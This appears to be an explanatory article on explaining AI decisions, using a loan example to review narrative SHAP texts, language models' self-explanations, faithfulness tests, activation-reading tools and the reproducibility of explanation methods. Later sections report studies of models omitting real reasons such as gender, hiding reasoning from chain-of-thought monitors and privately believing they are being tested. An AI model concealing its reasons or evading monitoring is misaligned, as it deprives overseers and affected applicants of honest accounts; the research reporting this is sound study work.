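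Martens and colleagues tested comprehension in a credit scoring task, where people answered significantly more questions correctly when the explanation was a story than when it was a SHAP plot. Two of the three questions with known answers asked people to choose a summary or statement that matched the explanation, which mainly tests whether they could read it. The third asked how changes in two features would probably affect the decision, which comes closer to testing whether they understood the model.

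The evidence that the texts improve decisions is weaker. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested 320 people. Those who saw narratives followed an AI's predictions more often than those who saw only the predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate. However, a language model made both the predictions and the narratives.

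Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested narrated SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use. The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the texts. To isolate the effect of the text, the researchers always gave the readers the SHAP values and varied only whether they included a text describing them. The text did not significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks. On one task, confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the right text. It rose to 3.90 with a text about a different week, an increase that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

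One of the tasks addresses Reiter's data quality challenge. The researchers corrupted some inputs, for example by making past winter consumption implausibly low, and asked the readers which forecasts were unreliable. The readers identified 30% of the unreliable forecasts without a text and only 15% with one. The texts had described the SHAP values as if the inputs were normal. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text. The result may not hold for people, but the warning would still be useful, because an accurate account of a calculation does not reveal that its inputs were wrong.

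### When the highlighted input has no name

A letter about a loan can use words like "income" and "debt" because the features already have names. An explanation of an image usually highlights pixels, and an explanation of a heart recording or a machine's vibrations may highlight time points. Theissler (2024) points out in *Explaining is not enough* that such highlighting shows where the relevant part of the input is but not why it mattered, and calls this the "non-inherent semantics problem". The location is sometimes enough, as when the highlighted pixels show a familiar object, but not for most time series or hard-to-interpret images.

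Any text about such an explanation therefore has to add a meaning. XAIstories gets this meaning from a second model, which divides an image into segments and assigns one of 133 labels to each. XAIstories then blurs one segment at a time and, if the classifier's answer changes, passes that segment's label to GPT-4. Suppose a classifier mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel, and blurring the segment labelled "sand" corrects the mistake. GPT-4 might then write that the classifier saw a camel because camels live in sandy places.

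Only the location in that sentence comes from testing the classifier. The word "sand" comes from the model that labelled the segments, and the remark about where camels live comes from GPT-4. The classifier may have responded to the colour, texture or lack of grass. More than 75% of participants found the image stories at least as convincing as their own, but they could not know what the classifier had responded to.

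An explanation can be hard to understand even when it names features correctly. Reiter recalls an ecology professor who struggled with explanations from a leaf-classification system because they used features other than those the professor normally relied on.

A developer can test an added word by changing only what it refers to. If the word is "sand", they could recolour the beach while keeping its texture, then replace the texture while keeping the colour, and see which change affects the output. If the text mentions "a sudden jolt" in a vibration recording, they could smooth out only the jolt. Each test needs an altered input and a judgement about what the word means, so it is much harder to automate than comparing a sentence with a table.

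## When a language model explains itself

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and answers "approve" or "refuse". The refused applicant can ask the model for its reasons and get a fluent paragraph within seconds. A model's account of its own answer is called a self-explanation. Unlike a text based on SHAP values, it comes with nothing to check it against. It is more output from the same model and may not describe how the model reached the answer.

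Anyone who trusts such a paragraph is assuming three things:

- The model has access to whatever produced its answer.
- It reports this accurately and leaves out nothing important.
- It would treat other applications as the report implies.

The last assumption is the easiest to test, because anyone can change the application and run the model again. If the model writes that a clean payment record would have led to approval, and then refuses the same application with a clean record, the explanation is wrong. Approval is weaker evidence for the other two assumptions, since an outsider who knew something about lending could have guessed the same thing.

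### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the reasoning model o3. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task used two to four features, such as age and education for income.

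The researchers built a small dataset for each task, with between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, that contained every combination of the permitted values. They collected each model's prediction for every case, so they knew exactly where its decision boundary lay and which counterfactual was nearest. The test had three steps:

1. Describe a case in words and ask the model for a prediction.
2. Ask it to change the case so that it would have predicted the opposite.
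3. Show it the changed case in a new conversation, where it cannot see its earlier answer, and check whether the prediction flips.

The researchers measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results, so the largest possible distance is 1. Suppose the lender's language model decides exactly as the old formula did, and that income and debt range from 0 to 100 and missed payments from 0 to 5. The nearest counterfactual for the refused applicant is an income of 52, at a distance of 0.12 / 3 = 0.04. "An income of 100, no missed payments and no debt" is also valid, but its distance is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.33, so it overshoots by 0.29.

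When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the prediction, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was usually much larger than necessary. The first and third rows of the table show this for o3, whose answers were valid every time.

| Results for o3 | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overshoot, asked freely | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Average overshoot of valid answers, asked for the smallest change | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
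| Found a nearest counterfactual, asked freely | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Found a nearest counterfactual, asked for the smallest change | 26% | 24% | 18% |

When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Almost any model of house prices would put that house above the threshold, so the answer reveals very little about o3.

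When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models tended to change the input too little. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, and o3's answers were valid only about 40% of the time. The valid answers overshot by very little, partly because a small change succeeds only when the case is already near the decision boundary. Across all models and datasets, the models found a nearest counterfactual in 2.9% of cases when the request didn't limit the size of the change and 14.9% when it asked for the smallest change, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

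Changing too little is the worse mistake for the applicant. If the model's explanation gave 45 as a sufficient income, they might spend a year reaching it and still be refused, with a score of −0.35.

### Possible causes of the failures

Mayne and colleagues checked whether their own test was causing the trade-off between valid answers and small changes. The trade-off persisted when they tried three other distance measures and 20 wordings of each request on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and when they increased the randomness of the models' output.

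A second possibility was that the models had no stable boundary to describe. The researchers asked Llama for its income predictions using 50 versions of the question. The predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that originally failed did so under all 50 versions.

Difficulty calculating distances may also explain some of the failures of models that do not reason at length. These models correctly picked which of four cases was closest to a given one between 58% and 72% of the time. The reasoning models scored between 98% and 100% but were no better at finding minimal counterfactuals.

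The best clue came from 30 examples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning that Mayne and colleagues read. The model compared distances competently but never tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model that it could not examine. Telling it to predict its own answers and revise its proposal raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers suggest that models don't learn this skill because training never rewards them for predicting how they would behave in a separate conversation. They leave open whether different training would help.

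The lender does not have to rely on this skill. It can check any proposed counterfactual by running the model once more, and it can search for a closer one by repeatedly halving the gap between a refused income and an approved one. If the model refuses an income of 40 and approves 100, the lender would try 70, 55, 47, 51, 53 and 52. These six runs would show that 52 is the lowest whole number that brings approval, assuming that the model answers consistently and that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. The explanation is then computed from the model's decisions, and the language model only has to put it into words.

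### Larger models and random answers

Nobody appears to have repeated the test of minimal counterfactuals on the leading models of 2026. The closest recent work, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), covers ten older open models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited each text as little as possible to reverse their own answer.

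Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that flipped the model's prediction. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and how often its edits succeeded, but their smallest model already had 27 billion parameters. Film reviews are also easier, because replacing "terrible" with "great" may be enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits were to the original text, but not whether a closer edit would have worked, so their results do not show that larger models can locate their own decision boundaries.

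They also found that a prompt can make an explanation more convincing and less faithful. When they told the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits became smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important. But the edits flipped the models' predictions less often.

Randomness complicates all such tests. Suppose a model approves a borderline application 40% of the time and refuses it on the first try. A counterfactual that changed only the applicant's middle name could then pass the test 40% of the time by chance. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) notes that an earlier method for testing self-generated counterfactuals is sound only for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. It proposes a way to generate counterfactuals for models whose outputs vary. Mayne and colleagues reduced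 the problem by turning randomness off for every model except o3, where this was not possible. A lender could run each version of an application many times and compare the approval rates.

### Whether an explanation helps others predict the model

A self-explanation can be useful without locating the decision boundary. If the model writes that missed payments count heavily against an applicant, a reader can better predict its decisions about other applicants, even without knowing that this one needed an income of 52.

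*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from real data on subjects such as diabetes and staff turnover. Five other language models acted as readers. They saw a model's answer to the first case in a pair and predicted its answer to the second, once without the model's explanation and once with it.

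The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. An explanation that made every prediction correct would score 100%, and one that made predictions worse would score below zero.

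Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain across models was 43% on the diabetes data but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have gained only 78%. The measured gain for that model was 36%, so most of the shortfall had some other cause.

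The average also doesn't show how often explanations mislead readers. For the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models with published figures, 6% to 9% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction, compared with 15% for the smallest model. An applicant who receives one of these explanations has no way to tell that it is misleading.

People may benefit less than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and predicted its answers to follow-up questions. When they also saw GPT-4's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the two-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

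Some participants predicted correctly before reading the explanation and incorrectly afterwards. One read a comparison between mail carriers and "more dangerous jobs" and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although the explanation did not settle the question. In the same study, language models gained much more as readers, by 15 to 31 points on average, depending on the model reading and the type of explanation. Their predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, while chance would give about 50%. The gains that Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence that an applicant or a loan officer would understand the model better.

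### Whether the model knows more than an outsider

An explanation could help readers simply because it is sensible. To test whether a model's own explanations contain anything more, Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain in each case.

| Model family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
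|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than the outsider's in every model family, by a statistically reliable margin. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged access to how they decide. But the outsider's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what readers learned did not depend on that access.

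The remaining tenth may have a simpler cause. If a model learned from its training data to treat education as more important than age, this could shape both its predictions and its explanations. The two would then agree even if the model generated its explanations without using information about its own workings. Similarly, a person who always votes for tall candidates and believes that height shows leadership would explain their votes fairly well without introspection.

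There is some more direct evidence of access. An October 2025 paper found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states, according to the summary on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's web page listing its research on the insides of models. Noticing some internal states is a much more limited ability than knowing which of them caused a loan refusal.

### Reasons that an explanation leaves out

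Even a model with access to its reasons might not report them. Researchers often test for this by adding a cue that could influence the model's answer. The lender could ask its model about an application, then ask again in a new conversation with an added note that a senior manager favours approval. If the answer changes from refusal to approval, the note probably caused the change. An explanation that mentions only the applicant's good income is then unfaithful, even if it is convincing. Miles Turpin and colleagues used such hidden cues in 2023, and later researchers applied the method to reasoning models.

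These tests work only when the model follows the hint. According to Mayne and colleagues, newer models do so less and less often, leaving few cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that ignores the manager's note is harder to mislead, but it may be no more likely to disclose its other reasons.

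Comparing pairs of real cases can reveal an omission without any hint. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle cannot explain both choices, and the explanation did not mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

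Mayne and colleagues think that most failures came from difficulty in describing how the model used relevant features, even though that example suggests that models hide biases. They base this on the income task, where explanations were more likely to mislead readers when the two people differed in education or occupation, which matter more to the prediction, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Their tests gave the models no clear incentive to misreport, and they do not know whether the results would hold if there were one.

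### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards because the model may have used it to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor models this way may not last.

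Reasoning written before the answer has not proved clearly more informative than explanations written after it. Hong and Roth found that the two helped language-model readers about equally. Mayne, Kang and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they gave their readers the models' reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

How complete a model's written reasoning can be depends partly on how much the model can do without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests this before companies release new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than the institute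 had expected.

One of the institute's tests required models to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times estimate the problems' difficulty, not how long the models took. Recent models were also better at keeping particular content out of their written reasoning when told to, though the report has no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

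Developers have found the same trend. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The lender's old formula takes three multiplications and a few additions, far less work than a 40-minute competition problem. A model that can solve competition problems without writing out any steps probably does not need to write anything to decide on a loan. Its written reasoning might still be accurate, but the lender could no longer argue that the model needed the text to decide and that the text must therefore contain the real reasons.

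### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computation instead of asking it to explain itself. As a language model processes text, it represents each point in the text as long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers are part of the computation, so an accurate translation of them would not depend on the model's own explanation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to explain its activations in words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. The researchers reward the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. For example, it might mention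 the user's occupation if the model has inferred this from the conversation.

In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning this in its text. The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

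The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. Suppose a description reads, "The applicant has a large debt and seems dishonest." If the second copy can reconstruct the activation from the part about debt, it may learn to ignore the rest, and training would do little to remove the false remark about dishonesty. Good reconstruction shows that the description as a whole contains the right information, but not that every statement in it is true, so the checks with other methods matter.

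A different tool, the Jacobian lens, reads off the concepts that a layer represents. It does this by calculating how small changes in the layer's activity affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest measurements. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

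In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey added that concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. Such a monitor can be useful even if it sometimes raises false alarms, because a person can investigate them, whereas a refused applicant would usually have no way to check a translation.

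## Whether explanations and the findings about them can be reproduced

A simple test of an explanation is to ask for it again. If the lender's software blamed the refusal on income on Monday and on the missed payment on Tuesday, the applicant would have reason to doubt both answers. But people who call explanations, or findings about them, "reproducible" may mean any of four things:

- A method gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same case.
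- Different methods give similar explanations of the same output.
- Another team can obtain the computed results in a published paper.
- A finding about the people who use explanations recurs with new participants.

Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. For example, a program that gave debt as the reason for every refusal would be consistent, but its explanations would often be wrong.

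Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, shows that computer scientists define "reproducibility" and "replicability" in conflicting ways, and borrows definitions from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how closely measurements agree under the same conditions, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change, for example the team or instrument. In one example, seven measurements of an ancient neck ring's weight ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams, mainly because a treatment in 1991 removed dirt and corrosion.

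### Running the same method twice

LIME's explanations can vary because each run makes its own randomly altered copies of the input. This doesn't matter for the lender's formula, because a linear fit recovers the same weights from any reasonably varied set of copies.

Suppose, though, a model also subtracted 0.5 from the score of anyone with debt above 25. If one run made three copies with debts of 15, 20 and 25, the fitted line would fall by 0.04 for each extra unit of debt. If another run made copies with debts of 15, 20 and 30, the line would fall by 0.076, so debt would look almost twice as important. Real runs use thousands of copies, which shrinks the differences but does not remove them.

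To measure the variation, researchers often rank the features by the size of their attributions in each run and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two runs. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and reversed rankings give −1. With more than two runs, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages ρ over every pair of runs. Swapping the top two features lowers ρ to 0.5 if there are three features, but only to 0.993 if there are 12, so ρ can be high even when the ranking has changed in a way that matters to the applicant.

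Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much explanations vary between runs of the same method, using a model that predicts incomes from 12 features. For each of 120 people, Patel ran KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The median rank correlation between runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The share of total attribution given to age varied about five times as much with LIME as with KernelSHAP. With each method, the three most important features usually stayed the same between runs.

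The stability of LIME's explanations differs between settings. In one test in *ITL-LIME* (2025), the features that LIME selected in repeated runs overlapped by 79%, compared with 100% for the paper's own method, which uses real cases instead of randomly altered copies. On images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) measured agreement over ten runs on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, and two versions designed to make more realistic alterations were less stable, at 0.852 and 0.723. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability scores for LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual method DiCE depended little on the number of runs, so a few runs may be enough to detect such differences.

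A lender could get the same LIME explanation for a decision every time by fixing the random seed. An auditor could then confirm what the lender told an applicant, but the explanation would still depend on an arbitrary number, and the fixed seed would hide the variation between runs. Averaging many runs would reduce that variation, and reporting a range for each attribution would show it.

Anyone who studies what makes explanations change also needs to know how much they vary between identical runs. Patel kept the model fixed and replaced each person's exact age with the middle of an age band. With three bands of equal width, KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed 59 times as much as it did between repeat runs, and LIME's changed three times as much. But in three of the six ways of banding age that Patel tried, LIME's attribution changed less than it did between repeat runs. Without repeat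 runs, a researcher could have reported those changes as a notable effect of the banding. The banding changed at most 5.8% of the predicted categories, so a lender that checked only its decisions could easily miss the change in its explanations.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought that the scores given to features were not comparable across methods.

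Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table applies them to the two attributions for the refused applicant. Measured from zero, the shares are +2.0 for income, −0.8 for the missed payment and −0.8 for debt. Measured from the average applicant, they are −0.5, −0.4 and +0.2. (The missed payment and debt tie in the first list, and the table ranks the missed payment higher.)

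| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Top features with the same rank | 3 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Top features with the same direction | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top features with the same rank and direction | 1 of 3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ for chosen features | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of chosen features in the same order | 3 of 3 |

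Four of the six measures show perfect agreement, even though income counts for the applicant in one list and against them in the other.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images divided into segments, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two other methods, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the results to settle, or far more than earlier work recommended.

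SHAP and LIME still ranked features differently in a 2026 credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. They shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but the rank correlation among those eight was 0.52, which is not statistically significant for so few features. LIME's most important feature, home ownership, was eleventh for SHAP.

### Errors and different questions

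Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which one is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance through choices such as the baseline. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The lender's formula shows how two exact methods can rank features differently. The gradient is the change in the score for one more unit of a feature: 0.05 for income, −0.8 for missed payments and −0.04 for debt. It ranks missed payments first. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the applicant's own value to get that feature's contribution to the score. This gives 2.0 for income and −0.8 each for missed payments and debt, so income ranks first.

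Krishna and colleagues' results on COMPAS fit this account, since the methods grouped according to what they calculate. Gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which gives the same result for a linear model when its baseline is zero. Gradient and Gradient × Input consistently disagreed with each other.

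Other disagreements involve errors. KernelSHAP's estimate is wrong if it differs from the exact Shapley value it is meant to approximate. LIME can also fit a line that describes the model badly. In Patel's experiment, the typical LIME line accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the model's outputs near the case, so its coefficients could misrepresent the model's behavior there.

Two explanations can both be correct but answer different questions, and the applicant asked only one. An applicant cannot tell from a chart headed "main reasons for refusal" whether it shows the effect of a small change or a comparison with the average applicant. Experts struggle too. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements between explanations, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing. A lender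 can also exploit these disagreements by choosing whichever method produces the least embarrassing answer.

A developer can often find out why two explanations disagree. If the disagreement shrinks with more samples, sampling error caused at least part of it. If it disappears when both methods use the same baseline and explain the same output, the methods were measuring different things. If the explanations imply different outputs for a changed application, the developer can run the model on that application to check them.

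*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree more about it. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Agreement is also much weaker evidence that the explanations are right when developers have trained the model to produce it.

### Recomputing published results

In *Recourse Bench* (June 2026), Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues tried to recompute the results of 27 methods for generating counterfactuals and recourse. They first sorted the methods by which original materials they could use.

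| Original materials used | Methods |
|---|---|
| Code and data | 18 |
| Data only, with new code | 2 |
| Neither | 7 |

These figures show what was available, not how many methods passed. Wachter and colleagues' method is one of the seven. Two others had original code, but it was in a programming language incompatible with the benchmark.

The researchers then checked each paper's claims:

1. List the main claims and the experiments that support them.
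2. Set aside claims that running a program cannot test, such as proofs.
3. Run the method and compare the results with any published numbers, counting a number as reproduced if it is within 15% of the original.
4. Label each claim as verified, partially verified or unverified.

Fifteen of the methods had published numbers to compare. Across their logs, 517 of 725 numbers (71%) were within 15% of the published value. The share varied from 32 of 32 for CFVAE to 57 of 132 for DiverseDist and 1 of 4 for Growing Spheres. Only three methods (APAS, CFVAE and ProPlace) had all their tested claims verified.

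The 71% figure leaves out 12 methods, including all seven without usable original materials. The label "partially verified" also covers very different amounts of evidence. For Wachter's method, the label rests on a small artificial test because the researchers did not reproduce the original law school results.

The benchmark also uses a measure without a pass mark, a version of the coefficient of variation taken from Belz's *QRA++* (2025):

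CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s / |m|

where n is the number of results, m is their mean and s is their standard deviation. The first factor corrects for small samples. Suppose a paper reports a validity of 0.90 and a new run gives 0.84. The mean is 0.87, the standard deviation is 0.0424 and n is 2, so

CV* = 1.125 × 0.0424 / 0.87 = 0.055

Belz also adjusts s upwards because s tends to be too low in small samples. This adjustment would give 0.069. Ahmed and colleagues describe the same adjustment, but their figures appear to omit it. Several of their logs have a maximum of 1.591, which is the value without this adjustment when one of two results is zero.

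For comparison, eight scores that Belz collected for one essay-grading program ranged from 0.680 to 0.732, with a CV* of 0.038. One researcher ran the original code in two software environments and got 0.680 in one and 0.722 in the other.

CV* is unreliable near zero, where results of 0 and 0.01 give 1.591, the same value as results of 0 and 100. Under the 15% rule, a drop in validity from 0.90 to 0.77 would pass, even though the share of failed counterfactuals would more than double, from 10% to 23%. Neither measure shows whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. Belz therefore recommends first measuring the variation under identical conditions, as Patel did for explanations.

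### New models and new data

Ahmed and colleagues also ran the methods on shared datasets, each time using up to 50 people with unfavourable predictions. The table shows some results for COMPAS. The third column of results comes from a separate check, which averaged results over four random samples of people.

| Method | Valid, linear model | Valid, neural network | Valid, neural network, four samples | Total seconds, linear model | Total seconds, neural network |
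|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 100% | 74% | 88% | 0.9 | 40.2 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 38% | 77% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LARR | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| PROBE | 100% | 68% | 74% | 16.0 | 675.2 |
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 264.7 | 255.2 |

Every published number for CFVAE could be reproduced, but the method did much worse on this neural network than on the linear model. LARR produced no valid counterfactuals for the COMPAS network, but when used on a network trained on credit data, it succeeded for 78% of people. Recomputing a paper's numbers can confirm that they were reported correctly, but a user with a different model or dataset still needs to test the method on it. Ahmed and colleagues mostly used the original papers' settings, so tuning might improve some methods' results.

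Some of the benchmark's own results differ widely between its main experiment and its check with four samples. CFVAE's validity on the neural network is 38% in the main results and 77% in the check, which gives a CV* of 0.54. Validity had a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points across the four samples, so the choice of people is unlikely to explain the gap. DiCE's average distance on the linear model also rises, from 0.35 to 1.25. Ahmed and colleagues describe the variation between samples as minor and do not discuss these differences.

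Their account of run times is also inconsistent. They write that methods like Wachter's "consistently execute in under a second", but their tables give about 40 seconds for the neural networks trained on COMPAS and credit data. These are totals for up to 50 people, so the statement could be true per person, at about 0.8 seconds each. But the same passage uses a total for DiCE, which it says can take hundreds of seconds. When both are measured the same way, DiCE took about six times as long as Wachter's method on the COMPAS network, a much smaller gap than the wording suggests. The slowest method, Feature Tweak, took more than 11 hours for the credit data, or nearly 14 minutes per person.

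A method can also score high on validity and still give unusable advice. On census data, methods such as ROAR and RBR changed all 51 encoded features on average, apparently including age and sex, which the benchmark lists as unchangeable.

Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods for robust recourse by generating advice with a model trained on one German credit dataset and checking it against a model trained on another. With neural networks, the share of people whose advice worked under both models ranged from 34% for PROBE to 100% for LARR. For APAS, 92% of the advice worked under the first model but only 42% under both. APAS was one of the three methods whose claims were fully verified, including that its advice survives plausible changes to the model. So a robustness result can be reproducible for the model changes in the original paper and still fail for a different change.

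### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Few researchers test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found such tests in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The true share is almost certainly higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for "user study", a common name for this kind of test. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated their methods with users. Its figure is probably a better guide to research on new methods. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part.

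*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. The table gives the effects on accuracy in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.09 would be about 1.4 percentage points if people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
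| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| **Against AI alone, by risk of bias** | | |
| Low risk | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| **Against AI alone, by type of explanation** | | |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |

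Most of the benefit to people's decisions comes from the AI's prediction, not the explanation. A study that only compares people who get both with people who get no AI help cannot separate the two effects. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) makes this point with an experiment in which an AI's predictions made people more accurate and adding explanations had no significant effect. If the experiment had not included a group that saw only the predictions, the explanations would have seemed to help.

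Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard checklist. Common problems were unclear assignment of participants to groups and the removal of participants afterwards. Studies at higher risk reported larger gains over AI alone, and the difference between the three risk levels was significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer significant (p = 0.06).

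This is a good reason to suspect that the 0.09 is too high, but only four of the 33 studies were at high risk. In the comparison with no AI, the low-risk studies reported the larger effect, but the difference was not significant. Haag also gives a p-value of 0.02 for the studies with some concerns, which contradicts their published interval.

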